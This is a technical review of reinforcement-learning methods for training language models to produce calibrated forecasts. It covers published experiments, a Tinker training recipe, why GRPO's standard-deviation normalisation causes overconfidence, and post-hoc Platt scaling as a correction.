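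| Model | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: ECE | Generated: Brier score | Generated: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat an untrained model seven times its size on both tests. Taking the median of seven forecasts from an untrained model barely helped, so the improvement did not come from cancelling random variation between answers.

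Before training, the model did hardly better than always answering 50%, and its probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average. Shifting the forecasts in each calibration bin by that bin's average error would have lowered its Metaculus Brier score by at least 0.047, because the average squared error cannot be less than the square of the average error. Training lowered the score by 0.068, so much of this gain could have come from better calibration. However, the shift uses the test outcomes and would work less well on new questions.

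In March 2026, Thinking Machines published Mantic's results with GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger starting model. Mantic first had research agents gather information on each of about 10,000 questions and stored the results as fixed prompts. The model then described when the event might happen by combining several probability distributions, each for a different scenario. A tool used the combined distribution to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline, and the reward was the Brier score of that probability.

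Training raised the model's score on Metaculus tournament questions from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the leading models. These are rescaled log scores. In terms of probability, the geometric mean of what the model gave to the actual outcomes rose from 65% to 69%. Always forecasting the previous tournament's base rate would give 58%.

Without the prepared research and the distribution tool, training added only about 3 points, and the model never reached the 38.6 that the full system scored before training. Together, the research and tool therefore helped more than training did, and they also made training more effective. Mantic changed both at once, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

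The trained model was also useful when combined with other models. With a budget of five forecasts, the best mix used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made similar predictions, so combining them helped little, while the trained model tended to make different errors. Removing it hurt the mix more than removing any other model except Grok 4. Thinking Machines does not mention whether Mantic chose the mix on separate questions. If Mantic chose it on the test questions, the same mix would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

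### Market prices instead of outcomes

After seeing outcome-based training fail, Levy used market prices as the target in his main experiment. The four-rollout example shows why this can work. If the market price is 70% and the reward is minus the squared distance from it, the four rewards are −0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.04. Subtracting their average gives advantages of +0.005, +0.015, +0.005 and −0.025, the same as the expected advantages in the table. With an accurate price, the model therefore gets this signal on every question, whereas outcomes provide it only on average.

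The model also learns the market's mistakes, and Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as trading variance for bias.

Levy took the 512 open Polymarket questions with the most trading and had a language model with web access summarize the news on each. He trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes in a single pass, with 16 rollouts per question. The reward for a forecast p against a market price m was

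m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p)

Higher is better, but the best possible score is not 0. If the market says 70%, a perfect match earns −0.61.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

All three models overtook the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training models of up to 7 billion parameters took two to three hours on one H100 processor. The final scores did not depend on model size, and Levy concludes that the short news summaries limited performance. With longer summaries, Claude improved considerably more than the trained models did.

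Errors in the summaries also led the models to make bad forecasts. One summary included the false conclusion that Israel and Iran had broken their 2025 ceasefire in a way that met the question's rules. Based on that summary, a trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was below 1%.

These scores measure agreement with the market, not how well the models predict events. The validation questions were the last 128 of the training run and did not come from a later period. Levy also found that eight of the 1,024 summaries he generated contained the market price or a number close to it. By his calculation, this could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, too little to explain the lead over Claude.

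The earlier, unsuccessful experiments trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, with past versions of Wikipedia articles as the source of information. In a 2026 essay, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, Levy reports that outcome-based training later worked after he switched to a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, added more search tools, and stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Because he made several changes, it is impossible to tell which one fixed the problem, but the later success shows that learning from yes-or-no outcomes does not always lead to the earlier collapse.

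The essay is also less favourable to market prices. Models trained on them improved quickly on heavily traded questions but did poorly on other kinds. Levy suspects that the models learned to find other people's published forecasts, which works only for events that attract a lot of commentary.

### A small run to repeat

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe for training a forecaster on Tinker, the company's remote training service. A reader with a Tinker account and the published code can start training with a single command. The code downloads a fixed version of a Prophet Arena dataset, which contains prediction-market questions with reference material from before each forecast.

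The training set contains 1,024 questions from events that closed before October 20, 2025. The validation set contains 256 questions from events that first appeared in the data on or after that date. The recipe excludes market prices from the prompts, and the model cannot search. It uses these settings:

- Qwen3.8-27B by default, with GLM-5.3 as an alternative
- LoRA of rank 32 with a learning rate of 0.0001
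- 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question
- 128 steps, which make two passes through the training questions
- a reward of one minus the Brier score, or 0 for an unreadable answer

Every 16 steps, the program tests the model on the validation questions, with eight forecasts per question. Always answering 50% scores 0.7500 on the reward's scale, and always answering the training base rate scores 0.7709. Accuracy in the table is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

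| Step | Qwen3.8-27B: reward | Accuracy | Valid format | GLM-5.3: reward | Accuracy | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7998 | 72.92% | 99.80% | 0.7952 | 72.53% | 98.63% |
| 16 | 0.8166 | 74.32% | 100.00% | 0.8254 | 74.78% | 99.95% |
| 32 | 0.8207 | 73.88% | 100.00% | 0.8224 | 74.41% | 99.95% |
| 48 | 0.8222 | 73.97% | 100.00% | 0.8058 | 72.36% | 100.00% |
| 64 | 0.8262 | 74.54% | 100.00% | 0.8413 | 77.32% | 100.00% |
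| 80 | 0.8202 | 73.61% | 100.00% | 0.8373 | 76.32% | 100.00% |
| 96 | 0.8071 | 72.22% | 99.90% | 0.8309 | 75.32% | 100.00% |
| 112 | 0.8288 | 74.78% | 100.00% | 0.8387 | 77.05% | 100.00% |
| 128 | 0.8294 | 75.34% | 100.00% | 0.8475 | 78.30% | 100.00% |

Training improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171 and GLM's from 0.205 to 0.153. Both models started only slightly better than the base rate, which scores 0.229, so training roughly doubled Qwen's margin over it and tripled GLM's.

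The scores also fluctuate. Qwen's reward fell by 0.013 between steps 80 and 96, then rose by 0.022, compared with a total gain of 0.030 over the run. Choosing the best-scoring step from such a table therefore partly selects for luck. The validation questions are not fully independent, because one event can produce several of them. For example, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid becomes three questions, one for each team winning and one for a draw, and only one can resolve yes.

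The models' knowledge cutoffs are also a concern. Thinking Machines notes that Qwen3.8 reportedly gives its own cutoff as early 2025, but that its developer has not confirmed this. The recipe gives no cutoff for GLM-5.3.

### Order and number of passes

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used a single pass through the questions in date order, while Chandak and colleagues did well with five passes in random order. The order and the number of passes are separate choices. Date order guards against leaks between questions, and a single pass keeps the model from learning the answers to individual questions.

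The recipe's results suggest that training beyond the first pass over the questions adds little. By step 64, the end of that pass, both models had made almost 90% of their total gain. The second pass doubled the amount of training but added only 0.003 to Qwen's reward and 0.006 to GLM's, less than the fluctuations between tests. Neither model got worse, so there is no sign here of the severe overfitting that *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes. That paper reports no measurements of the overfitting, and how many passes it takes for a model to overfit probably depends on the model's size, the learning rate and the number of questions.

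If new questions are available, training on them is a better use of computing time than a second pass over the old ones. In a single pass, the model answers each question before training on it, so the training rewards also measure how well it forecasts unseen questions. On later passes, a widening gap between training and validation rewards would suggest that the model is memorizing answers.

*FutureWorld* has to train in date order because it uses events that have not yet happened. At 20:00 each day, the model forecasts up to 500 events that should resolve the next day. At 20:30 the following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. Over eight days, three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

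This schedule has two drawbacks. During five days of observation, the system discarded about 36% of questions because it could not find their outcomes in time. The model also generates each evening's forecasts half an hour before training on the previous day's outcomes, so every update uses answers from a slightly older version of the model. If questions took months to resolve, those answers would come from a much older version.

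### Group size and batch size

Researchers also have to decide how to divide their computing budget between more questions and more rollouts per question.

| Study | Questions per step | Rollouts per question | Forecasts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 | 4 | 128 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 32 | 8 | 256 |
| Mantic | 64 | 8 | 512 |
| *Forecasting with RL* | 16 | 32 | 512 |
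| Chandak and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 2,048 |

Mantic and the Tinker recipe both use 512 forecasts per step, but Mantic's cover 64 questions and the recipe's only 16. More rollouts per question give a better estimate of how the model's answers vary, but they are all scored against the same outcome, so they don't reduce the noise from that outcome. If the questions were independent, this noise would be twice as large in the recipe's steps as in Mantic's, which may be one reason for the recipe's uneven progress. Adding questions is therefore better than adding rollouts when resolved questions are plentiful, though more rollouts still make fuller use of each question when they are scarce.

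*we should be scaling rl on forecasting* gives another reason to avoid large groups. A big enough group will almost always contain forecasts near 0% and near 100%, and whichever matches the outcome gets the largest advantage. Levy found this a serious problem with small models, whose answers vary more. Ye and colleagues' result implies that a larger group does not change the direction of the expected update as long as training only subtracts the average. The extreme forecasts earn less reward on average, so the harm would have to come from noise in individual updates or from other parts of the algorithm. Levy suggests asking the model for a date instead of a yes-or-no probability, much as Mantic does, because a distribution over dates gives it more to learn from than a single yes or no.

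Larger batches should average out more of the luck, but Thinking Machines reports, without explaining why, that batches above 64 questions tended to make Mantic's training unstable. Chandak and colleagues' success does not contradict this, because they collected 256 questions at a time but split them into batches of 64 for the updates. Researchers can also reduce noise by lowering the learning rate once large early updates have corrected the obvious errors, so that the smaller later updates average over many outcomes.

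### Staying close to the original model

Many reinforcement learning runs include a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the model's probabilities for its words move away from those of a reference model. It is meant to keep training from damaging the model's other abilities. Chandak and colleagues and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* both gave it a small weight, 0.005. Turtel and colleagues used no penalty in their comparison of scoring rules, arguing that it makes the model give up forecast quality to stay similar to the reference.

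The formula behind DPO gives the size of this trade-off when the penalty applies to the whole response. If the true chance is 70%, the expected Brier rewards of a 70% and a 90% forecast differ by 0.04. With a penalty weight of 0.005, the best solution multiplies the original model's odds of answering 70% rather than 90% by e^(0.04 ÷ 0.005), or about 3,000. For 70% and 75%, the rewards differ by only 0.0025, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.6. The penalty therefore does little to preserve large errors, but it does preserve small ones that the original model tended to make.

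The effect of the KL penalty also depends on the reference model. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* regularly replaces the reference with the current model, so the penalty slows each stage of training but doesn't keep the final forecasts close to the original ones. No forecasting study has compared runs that differ only in the KL penalty. Leaving it out is the more natural choice for accurate probabilities, as long as researchers check the model's answers for signs of damage.

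## How training produces overconfidence and how to prevent it

A proper score gives the best average reward to the honest probability, yet several models trained with proper scores have drifted towards 0% and 100%. The drift comes mainly from how ordinary GRPO changes the scores before using them, not from the scoring rules. Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which distorts the forecasts. Repeated training on the same questions and the luck in single outcomes can also distort forecasts, but they need different remedies.

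### What the division does to four forecasts

In the earlier example, four rollouts forecast 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for an event with a 70% chance. With only the average subtracted, training favours 70% and discourages 90%. Also dividing by the standard deviation reverses this. The four Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so GRPO divides the advantages by about three times as much when the event doesn't happen.

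| Forecast | Normalised advantage if the event happens | If it does not | Expected, normalised | Expected, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 | −0.025 |

Before the division, the 90% forecast loses 3.6 times as much on a miss as it gains on a hit. Hits are only 2.3 times as common as misses, so the forecast loses on average. After the division, it loses 1.2 times as much on a miss as it gains on a hit, so it gains on average. With these four rollouts, a forecast of about 87% would have the highest expected advantage.

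### Why the drift continues

The same thing happens with any smooth proper score once the rollouts on a question roughly agree. Suppose they all lie near some probability c, with a standard deviation of s. By the slope formula for proper rewards, a forecast slightly higher than the average, by an amount d, earns an extra w(c)(1 − c)d if the event happens and loses w(c)cd if it doesn't. The standard deviations of the rewards are w(c)(1 − c)s and w(c)cs. Dividing cancels everything except the direction of the outcome, so the advantage is d/s after a "yes" and −d/s after a "no". If the true chance is q, the expected advantage is

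(2q − 1) × d/s

On average, the normalised update favours the higher forecast whenever the true chance, q, is above 50%, regardless of where the forecasts now stand. If the true chance is 70% and the rollouts cluster around 90%, the forecasts should come down, but the normalised update raises them as strongly as if they clustered around 60%. Absolute error, an improper score, has the same flaw. Ranking pairs of forecasts by their distance from the outcome also ignores the size of a miss.

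The distortion can also be described as a training target that changes with the model's forecast. When forecasts are closely spaced, the normalised update pushes the model toward a probability whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the model currently states.

| Current forecasts, when the true chance is 70% | Probability that the normalised update favours |
|---|---|
| around 50% | 70% |
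| around 70% | 84% |
| around 84% | 93% |
| around 93% | 97% |

The forecasts of a model that starts near 50% therefore move in the right direction at first, then overshoot. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also does no harm when the rollouts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, because the rewards then vary equally after either outcome. Ordinary GRPO can improve a forecaster early in training and make it worse later, as its answers converge.

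In mathematics, dividing by the spread of rewards keeps questions with widely differing rewards from dominating an update. Each problem has one correct answer, so the division changes how much the problem counts but not which answer training favours. A forecasting question can resolve yes or no, and the division gives the two outcomes different weights.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also amplifies trivial differences. If the event happens, rollouts at 69%, 70% and 71% earn Brier rewards about 0.006 apart, but normalisation turns these into advantages of roughly −1.2, 0 and +1.2. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this problem for rewards in general. Normalisation helps when reward differences are reliable but does harm when they are small and noisy. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward, removing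 the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's writing.

### Experiments with known probabilities and with genes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first tested the effect on 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions, for which they knew the true chances. The questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes". In place of a language model, they trained a table that learned, for each category, how often to answer each whole percentage from 1% to 99%. The reward for each answer was its log score on a single outcome.

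They compared GRPO, with and without normalisation, against two other methods that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), like ReMax, compares each rollout with a learned baseline, while REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the average of the other rollouts in the group.

With ordinary GRPO, the model ended up answering 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a true rate above 50%. The true rates were spread evenly, so those above 50% averaged about 75%, some 24 points below the model's answer. That gap is consistent with its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239. The other three methods had ECEs of 0.005 or less.

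The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and laboratory data. The model estimated the chance that suppressing a given gene in a cell would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on genes held out from training.

| Method | Simulated: ECE | Simulated: AUC-ROC | Genes: ECE | Genes: AUC-ROC | Genes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
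| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Accuracy hardly differed between the methods, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence. Discrimination, the ability to rank likelier events above less likely ones, did get worse. If a model gives 99% to both an event with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance, no correction after training can recover their order from the forecasts alone.

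The gene comparison shows ordinary GRPO near its worst. Its validation score began falling early, but Bereket and Leskovec tested the version from step 180 to see where the method would settle. The other methods had their best validation scores at step 180. Stopping ordinary GRPO earlier would have made the gap smaller. The simulation doesn't have this problem, and there the division is clearly the cause, because it is the only difference between GRPO with and without normalisation.

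Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as a cause of overconfidence in their simulation. PPO and GRPO usually clip updates, which limits how far one batch can change the model's probabilities. Neither a loose limit nor a very tight one noticeably changed calibration.

They prove that subtracting the group average does not distort the expected update. For the normalised version, they derive an approximation that assumes large groups and ignores the link between a group's average and its spread. In their simulations, as forecasts concentrate above 50%, rewards vary more after a "no" than after a "yes", which shrinks the penalty for a confident miss. They find the same pattern for the Brier score and expect it for strictly proper scores in general, but do not prove it.

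### Questions with several answers

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of possible answers. Let q(k) be the true chance of answer k, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if k turns out to be right. With very large groups and the same evidence for every rollout, normalised training aims at probabilities proportional to

q(k) ÷ (σ(k) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if the scores vary by the same amount whichever answer is right. A very large ε would nearly remove both the distortion and the normalisation. Ye and colleagues set ε to one millionth.

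The formula shows that normalised training can also make probabilities flatter than the true chances. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the rollouts' scores vary twice as much if the favourite wins as if either of the others does. The target of normalised training would then be 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter and makes the wrong candidate the favourite. Probabilities are guaranteed to sharpen or stay the same only if the scores vary less when a likelier answer turns out to be correct. On a yes-or-no question, if the true chance is 70% but the rollouts cluster around 30%, the target is 50%.

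Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air four times, using the Brier or log score as the reward, each with and without normalisation. The model searched for its own evidence, so rollouts on the same question could draw on different reading, which the theory doesn't account for. The table gives results for 3,188 test forecasts after 39 training steps. The Brier scores are on the paper's summed scale, which runs up to 2.

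| Reward | Normalised | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Normalisation worsened both scores under both rewards. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with normalisation was worse than no training on this measure. Under the Brier reward, part of the difference came from unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Excluding them cuts the gap between training with and without normalisation from 0.09 to about 0.04 under the Brier reward, but leaves it at about 0.09 under the log reward.

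Ye and colleagues therefore also compared each pair only on forecasts that both models had completed. The differences in both scores remained significant, but the differences in accuracy did not (p = 0.099 under the Brier reward and 0.114 under the log reward). In Murphy's decomposition, most of the loss came from reliability rather than resolution. The distortion in these runs was overconfidence, since the normalised models stated higher probabilities for their leading answers without being right correspondingly more often.

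The remedy is to leave out the division, as RLOO and PPO do. Some training software instead divides every advantage in a batch by the same number, which preserves the relative weight of hits and misses within each update.

### When extreme forecasts are a problem

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reported symptoms of overconfidence in event forecasting before these explanations appeared. When its 14-billion-parameter model was trained with ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its test forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. When the model was trained without normalisation, the share of forecasts in those ranges was 7.9%.

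One question was whether Trump would mention Ukraine at least 20 times at a press event with Macron. The model wrote that the probability was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. In another case, it concluded that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". Both answers are more certain than the reasoning behind them. The Brier reward may have contributed to the exact zeros because it barely penalizes small errors near zero.

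Extreme forecasts are not overconfident if the events happen about as often as predicted. One test question was whether London's highest temperature on a certain day would fall between 37 and 38 degrees Fahrenheit. Most ranges this narrow should get a low probability, and a forecaster who never went below 10% would be underconfident. In the five-rule experiment by Turtel and colleagues, training both produced more low forecasts and improved calibration.

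*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* also reports that 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges after training on the larger dataset with safeguards against bad output, compared with 7.9% in the smaller run without safeguards. The same caution applies here, because the two runs differed in both data and safeguards, and the increase may have been justified. On the larger dataset, GRPO without normalisation had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for Polymarket prices.

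Counting outcomes can show whether a model is overconfident. If it gives 400 held-out events an average probability of 5%, about 20 should happen, with a standard deviation of about four. A count of 24 would be no cause for concern, but 40 would mean that the model had been overconfident. Low and high forecasts should be checked separately, keeping the direction of the error, because expected calibration error (ECE) treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. A model that puts every forecast ten percentage points too low is biased towards "no" rather than overconfident, even though its low forecasts look overconfident.

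### Gibberish and output safeguards

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the model trained without normalisation still sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, as in an answer about how many yards Patrick Mahomes would run in the Super Bowl. Other answers contained incomplete words or ungrammatical sentences. The paper says that large, noisy datasets can lead to such errors, especially when the reward does not distinguish valid forecasts from invalid ones.

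For the larger runs, the researchers reduced each response's reward in proportion to the amount of such text. They also limited the length of the text and used an early-stopping rule, which the paper does not describe. Gibberish became less common but did not disappear, though the paper gives no counts. The researchers added these safeguards at the same time as they increased the data tenfold, so it is unclear which of the changes helped.

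The other experiments suggest that removing normalisation does not by itself damage output. In Ye and colleagues' pair of Brier-reward runs, the normalised model produced 121 unusable forecasts and the unnormalised model produced 3. Both runs penalised badly formatted answers. A sensible approach is to leave out the normalising division and penalise invalid output separately, rather than keep the division for stability. Researchers also need to read a sample of the reasoning, because an answer can contain a valid number after pages of nonsense.

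### Memorized outcomes and early stopping

Training on the same questions repeatedly can make a model overconfident even when the training algorithm is sound. Suppose a model sees ten unrelated questions that each have a 70% chance of "yes" on the evidence, and seven resolve yes. On the first pass, forecasting 70% for all ten earns the best expected Brier reward, −0.21. If the model recognizes the questions on a later pass, it can forecast 100% for the seven and 0% for the other three and earn a perfect reward. The scoring rule still rewards honest probabilities, but the model now knows the answers to these questions, and it may also become overconfident on new ones.

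Lee and colleagues warn that enough passes through the same questions can push forecasts towards 0% and 100%. They think this probably means the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggest early stopping as one remedy. But repeated passes don't always lead to memorizing. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes through their gene questions, and the three methods without normalisation scored best on validation questions at the fifteenth pass. The ECEs of these methods on held-out genes were all 0.04 or less. News events may be easier to memorize than gene experiments, so this result doesn't show how many passes are safe for forecasting.

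Early stopping means saving the model at intervals, testing each version on questions outside the training set, and keeping the best one. The test should use a proper score rather than accuracy, which would have revealed little in either the gene experiment or Ye and colleagues' comparison. Ye and colleagues chose among saved versions using 344 forecasts made at different dates, but these covered only 80 events. With so few events, small differences between versions may be due to luck.

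Early stopping works better against memorizing than against normalisation, because a model that memorizes may forecast well until repeated passes over the data begin to do damage. A normalised update can push the model toward the wrong probabilities as soon as the rollouts begin to agree, so an early version may already be partly distorted while still improving in other ways.

### Noise in single outcomes

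Luck in individual outcomes is a third problem, and it does not push forecasts consistently in one direction. Without normalisation, the errors cancel on average, but a training run may be too short for that to happen. Levy repeated his school-mathematics experiment with two different sets of random yes-or-no outcomes. One result was close to that of training on the true answers, and the other was close to that of rewarding only the format. The questions were identical, so the difference in how much the model appeared to learn came from the random outcomes and ordinary variation between runs.

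Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate, at each play of a National Football League game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. They first based its reward on the Brier score of each forecast against the final result, and its calibration got worse.

The paper identifies two causes of overconfidence. First, the result of a game is a single draw from the probability that the model is trying to estimate, so the reward pulled forecasts towards whichever team happened to win. Plays from the same game share that result, so well over a hundred forecasts may depend on one piece of luck, and adding plays helps much less than adding games. Second, optimizing the final probability also changed the reasoning before it, until the arguments became incoherent.

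To reduce the noise, Singh and colleagues replaced the game's result with a win rate estimated from past games in similar situations. If teams in some situation win 70% of the time, a single result has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, while the average of 100 independent results has a standard deviation of less than 5. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model answer without reasoning or used a gradient mask, which excludes the reasoning from the update and trains only the forecast.

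Trained this way to answer directly, a model with 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general model without forecasting training. However, the larger general model and a simple statistical table both had the same Brier score as the small model, so the small model had learned to state well-calibrated probabilities but not to predict games better than the table. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's slight remaining advantage to live information about the game. The gradient mask kept the reasoning consistent with the forecast, but it also prevents training from directly improving the reasoning.

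The method suits football because many games pass through similar situations. Xu and colleagues note that even in football, grouping situations by similarity leaves some noise because each group contains a limited number of examples. Few past negotiations resemble the one between Russia and Ukraine closely enough to help estimate a rate. A broad group such as "peace talks" would contain more cases, but its average would ignore most of the news about this one.

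Lee and colleagues suggest training on outcomes when many similar events are available and on market prices when few are. They also propose training on a market price from some time after the forecast date. Suppose an event has a 70% chance in December, and by February the market price will move to 90% with probability 0.6 or to 40% with probability 0.4. The February price still averages 70%, but its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.21 for the final outcome. Training on the later price works only if that price is accurate and is left out of the model's input.

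Turtel and colleagues improved calibration with single outcomes as the reward and no normalisation, so single outcomes can work despite Singh and colleagues' failure. Turtel and colleagues' questions covered many separate events, whereas the football forecasts came in groups that shared a result. For news questions, it therefore makes sense to start with Turtel and colleagues' approach and look for a less noisy target if repeated runs give different results.

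### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Many forecasts below 10% or above 90% | Count how often those events happen, on held-out questions and separately for each end | If the forecasts are too extreme, remove standard-deviation normalisation; if the frequencies match, change nothing |
| Brier or log score worsens while accuracy holds | Test every saved version with a proper score | Remove normalisation and retrain; meanwhile, use the best earlier version |
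| Training reward rises while validation reward falls | Compare forecasts on repeated questions with forecasts on new ones | Stop earlier, make fewer passes or add new questions |
| Results differ widely between training runs | Repeat the run with another random seed, and count independent events rather than forecasts | Add separate events, lower the learning rate, or use a reliable win rate or market price as the target |
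| Mixed languages, broken sentences or missing numbers | Read a sample of full responses and count unusable answers | Penalize invalid output, limit its length and keep an earlier version |
| Reasoning that does not support the forecast | Remove the final number and ask another model what probability the reasoning implies | Try a gradient mask, or train the model to answer directly |

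## Correcting the probabilities of an unchanged model

If events to which a model assigns a 90% probability happen only 70% of the time, users can read its 90% as 70%. Estimating this correction requires resolved questions, as training does, but does not change the model. It might therefore provide some of the benefits of training with far less computation.

Earlier results suggest that better calibration alone could account for around 60% to 70% of the improvement from training. Training lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score on Metaculus questions by 0.068, and removing the average error in each calibration bin instead would have lowered it by at least 0.047. The same calculation gives 0.030 out of 0.045 on generated questions, and 0.012 out of 0.021 for the GPT-OSS-120B that Turtel and colleagues trained with the log reward. A usable correction would achieve less, because it has to be fitted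 on questions outside the test.

### Platt scaling

The standard method, Platt scaling, works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Platt scaling multiplies them by one number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability:

corrected p = σ(a × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b)

A value of *a* below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and a value above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. A negative *b* lowers every forecast. Fitting finds the values of *a* and *b* that give the best average log score on resolved questions. Because there are only two numbers to fit, a few hundred outcomes give fairly precise estimates. With 200 questions and a typical base rate, the estimate of *b* varies by about 0.16 by chance, which moves a 50% forecast by four percentage points.

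Suppose a model forecast 90% on 100 questions, of which 70 resolved yes, and 10% on another 100, of which 20 resolved yes. The best fit, a = 0.508 and b = −0.27, corrects 90% to 70% and 10% to 20%, matching the observed frequencies. It also gives corrections for probabilities that the model has not forecast before.

| Stated forecast | Log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
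| 97% | 3.48 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.06 | 48% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.39 | 20% |

On the 200 questions, the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.185. As long as a is positive, the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so AUC-ROC cannot change. The formula also cannot separate likelier events from less likely ones that received the same forecast.

Isotonic regression, a common alternative, replaces the smooth curve with a step function that never decreases. It can fit more irregular errors but needs more data. Like the smooth curve, it cannot reverse the order of two forecasts.

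### Corrections that do not carry over

The right correction depends on the model and the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages ten forecasts, which tend to be too close to 50%. It therefore moves them away from 50%, with a fixed at √3 and b at zero, so that 60% becomes 67%. On a set of ForecastBench questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the correction to other questions from the same set lowered it to 0.1071. Fitting it to Halawi and colleagues' older dataset gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104.

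*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same √3 correction to another system's average forecasts and made them worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. If ordinary GRPO has already made a model overconfident, this correction would make it more so.

A single model can need different corrections for questions from different sources. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. The remedy is to fit a shared a and b plus a separate offset for each source. This can change the order of forecasts from different sources, and so slightly improve the overall ranking, but only because it uses the source as well as the original probability.

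### The same model corrected and trained

The most direct comparison of correction and training comes from biology rather than news. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for example that a drug makes a gene more active in a particular cancer cell line. Half of the hypotheses were true, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a Brier reward, once to answer directly and once to reason first. They also applied Platt scaling to the original model's probabilities, fitting the correction on half of the test questions in each of three domains and applying it to the other half.

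| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Direct answer: Brier score | AUC-ROC | With reasoning: Brier score | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.297 | 0.704 |
| Untrained, Platt scaling | 0.232 | 0.658 | 0.215 | 0.703 |
| Trained | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.207 | 0.733 |
| Trained, Platt scaling | 0.192 | 0.772 | 0.206 | 0.733 |

Platt scaling achieved 73% of the improvement from training when the model answered directly and 91% when it reasoned first. The untrained model's probabilities were mostly too low, an error that a single shift largely removes. Training accounted for the rest by improving the ranking, which Platt scaling left alone. (The tiny changes in AUC-ROC arise because the two halves of the test received slightly different formulas.)

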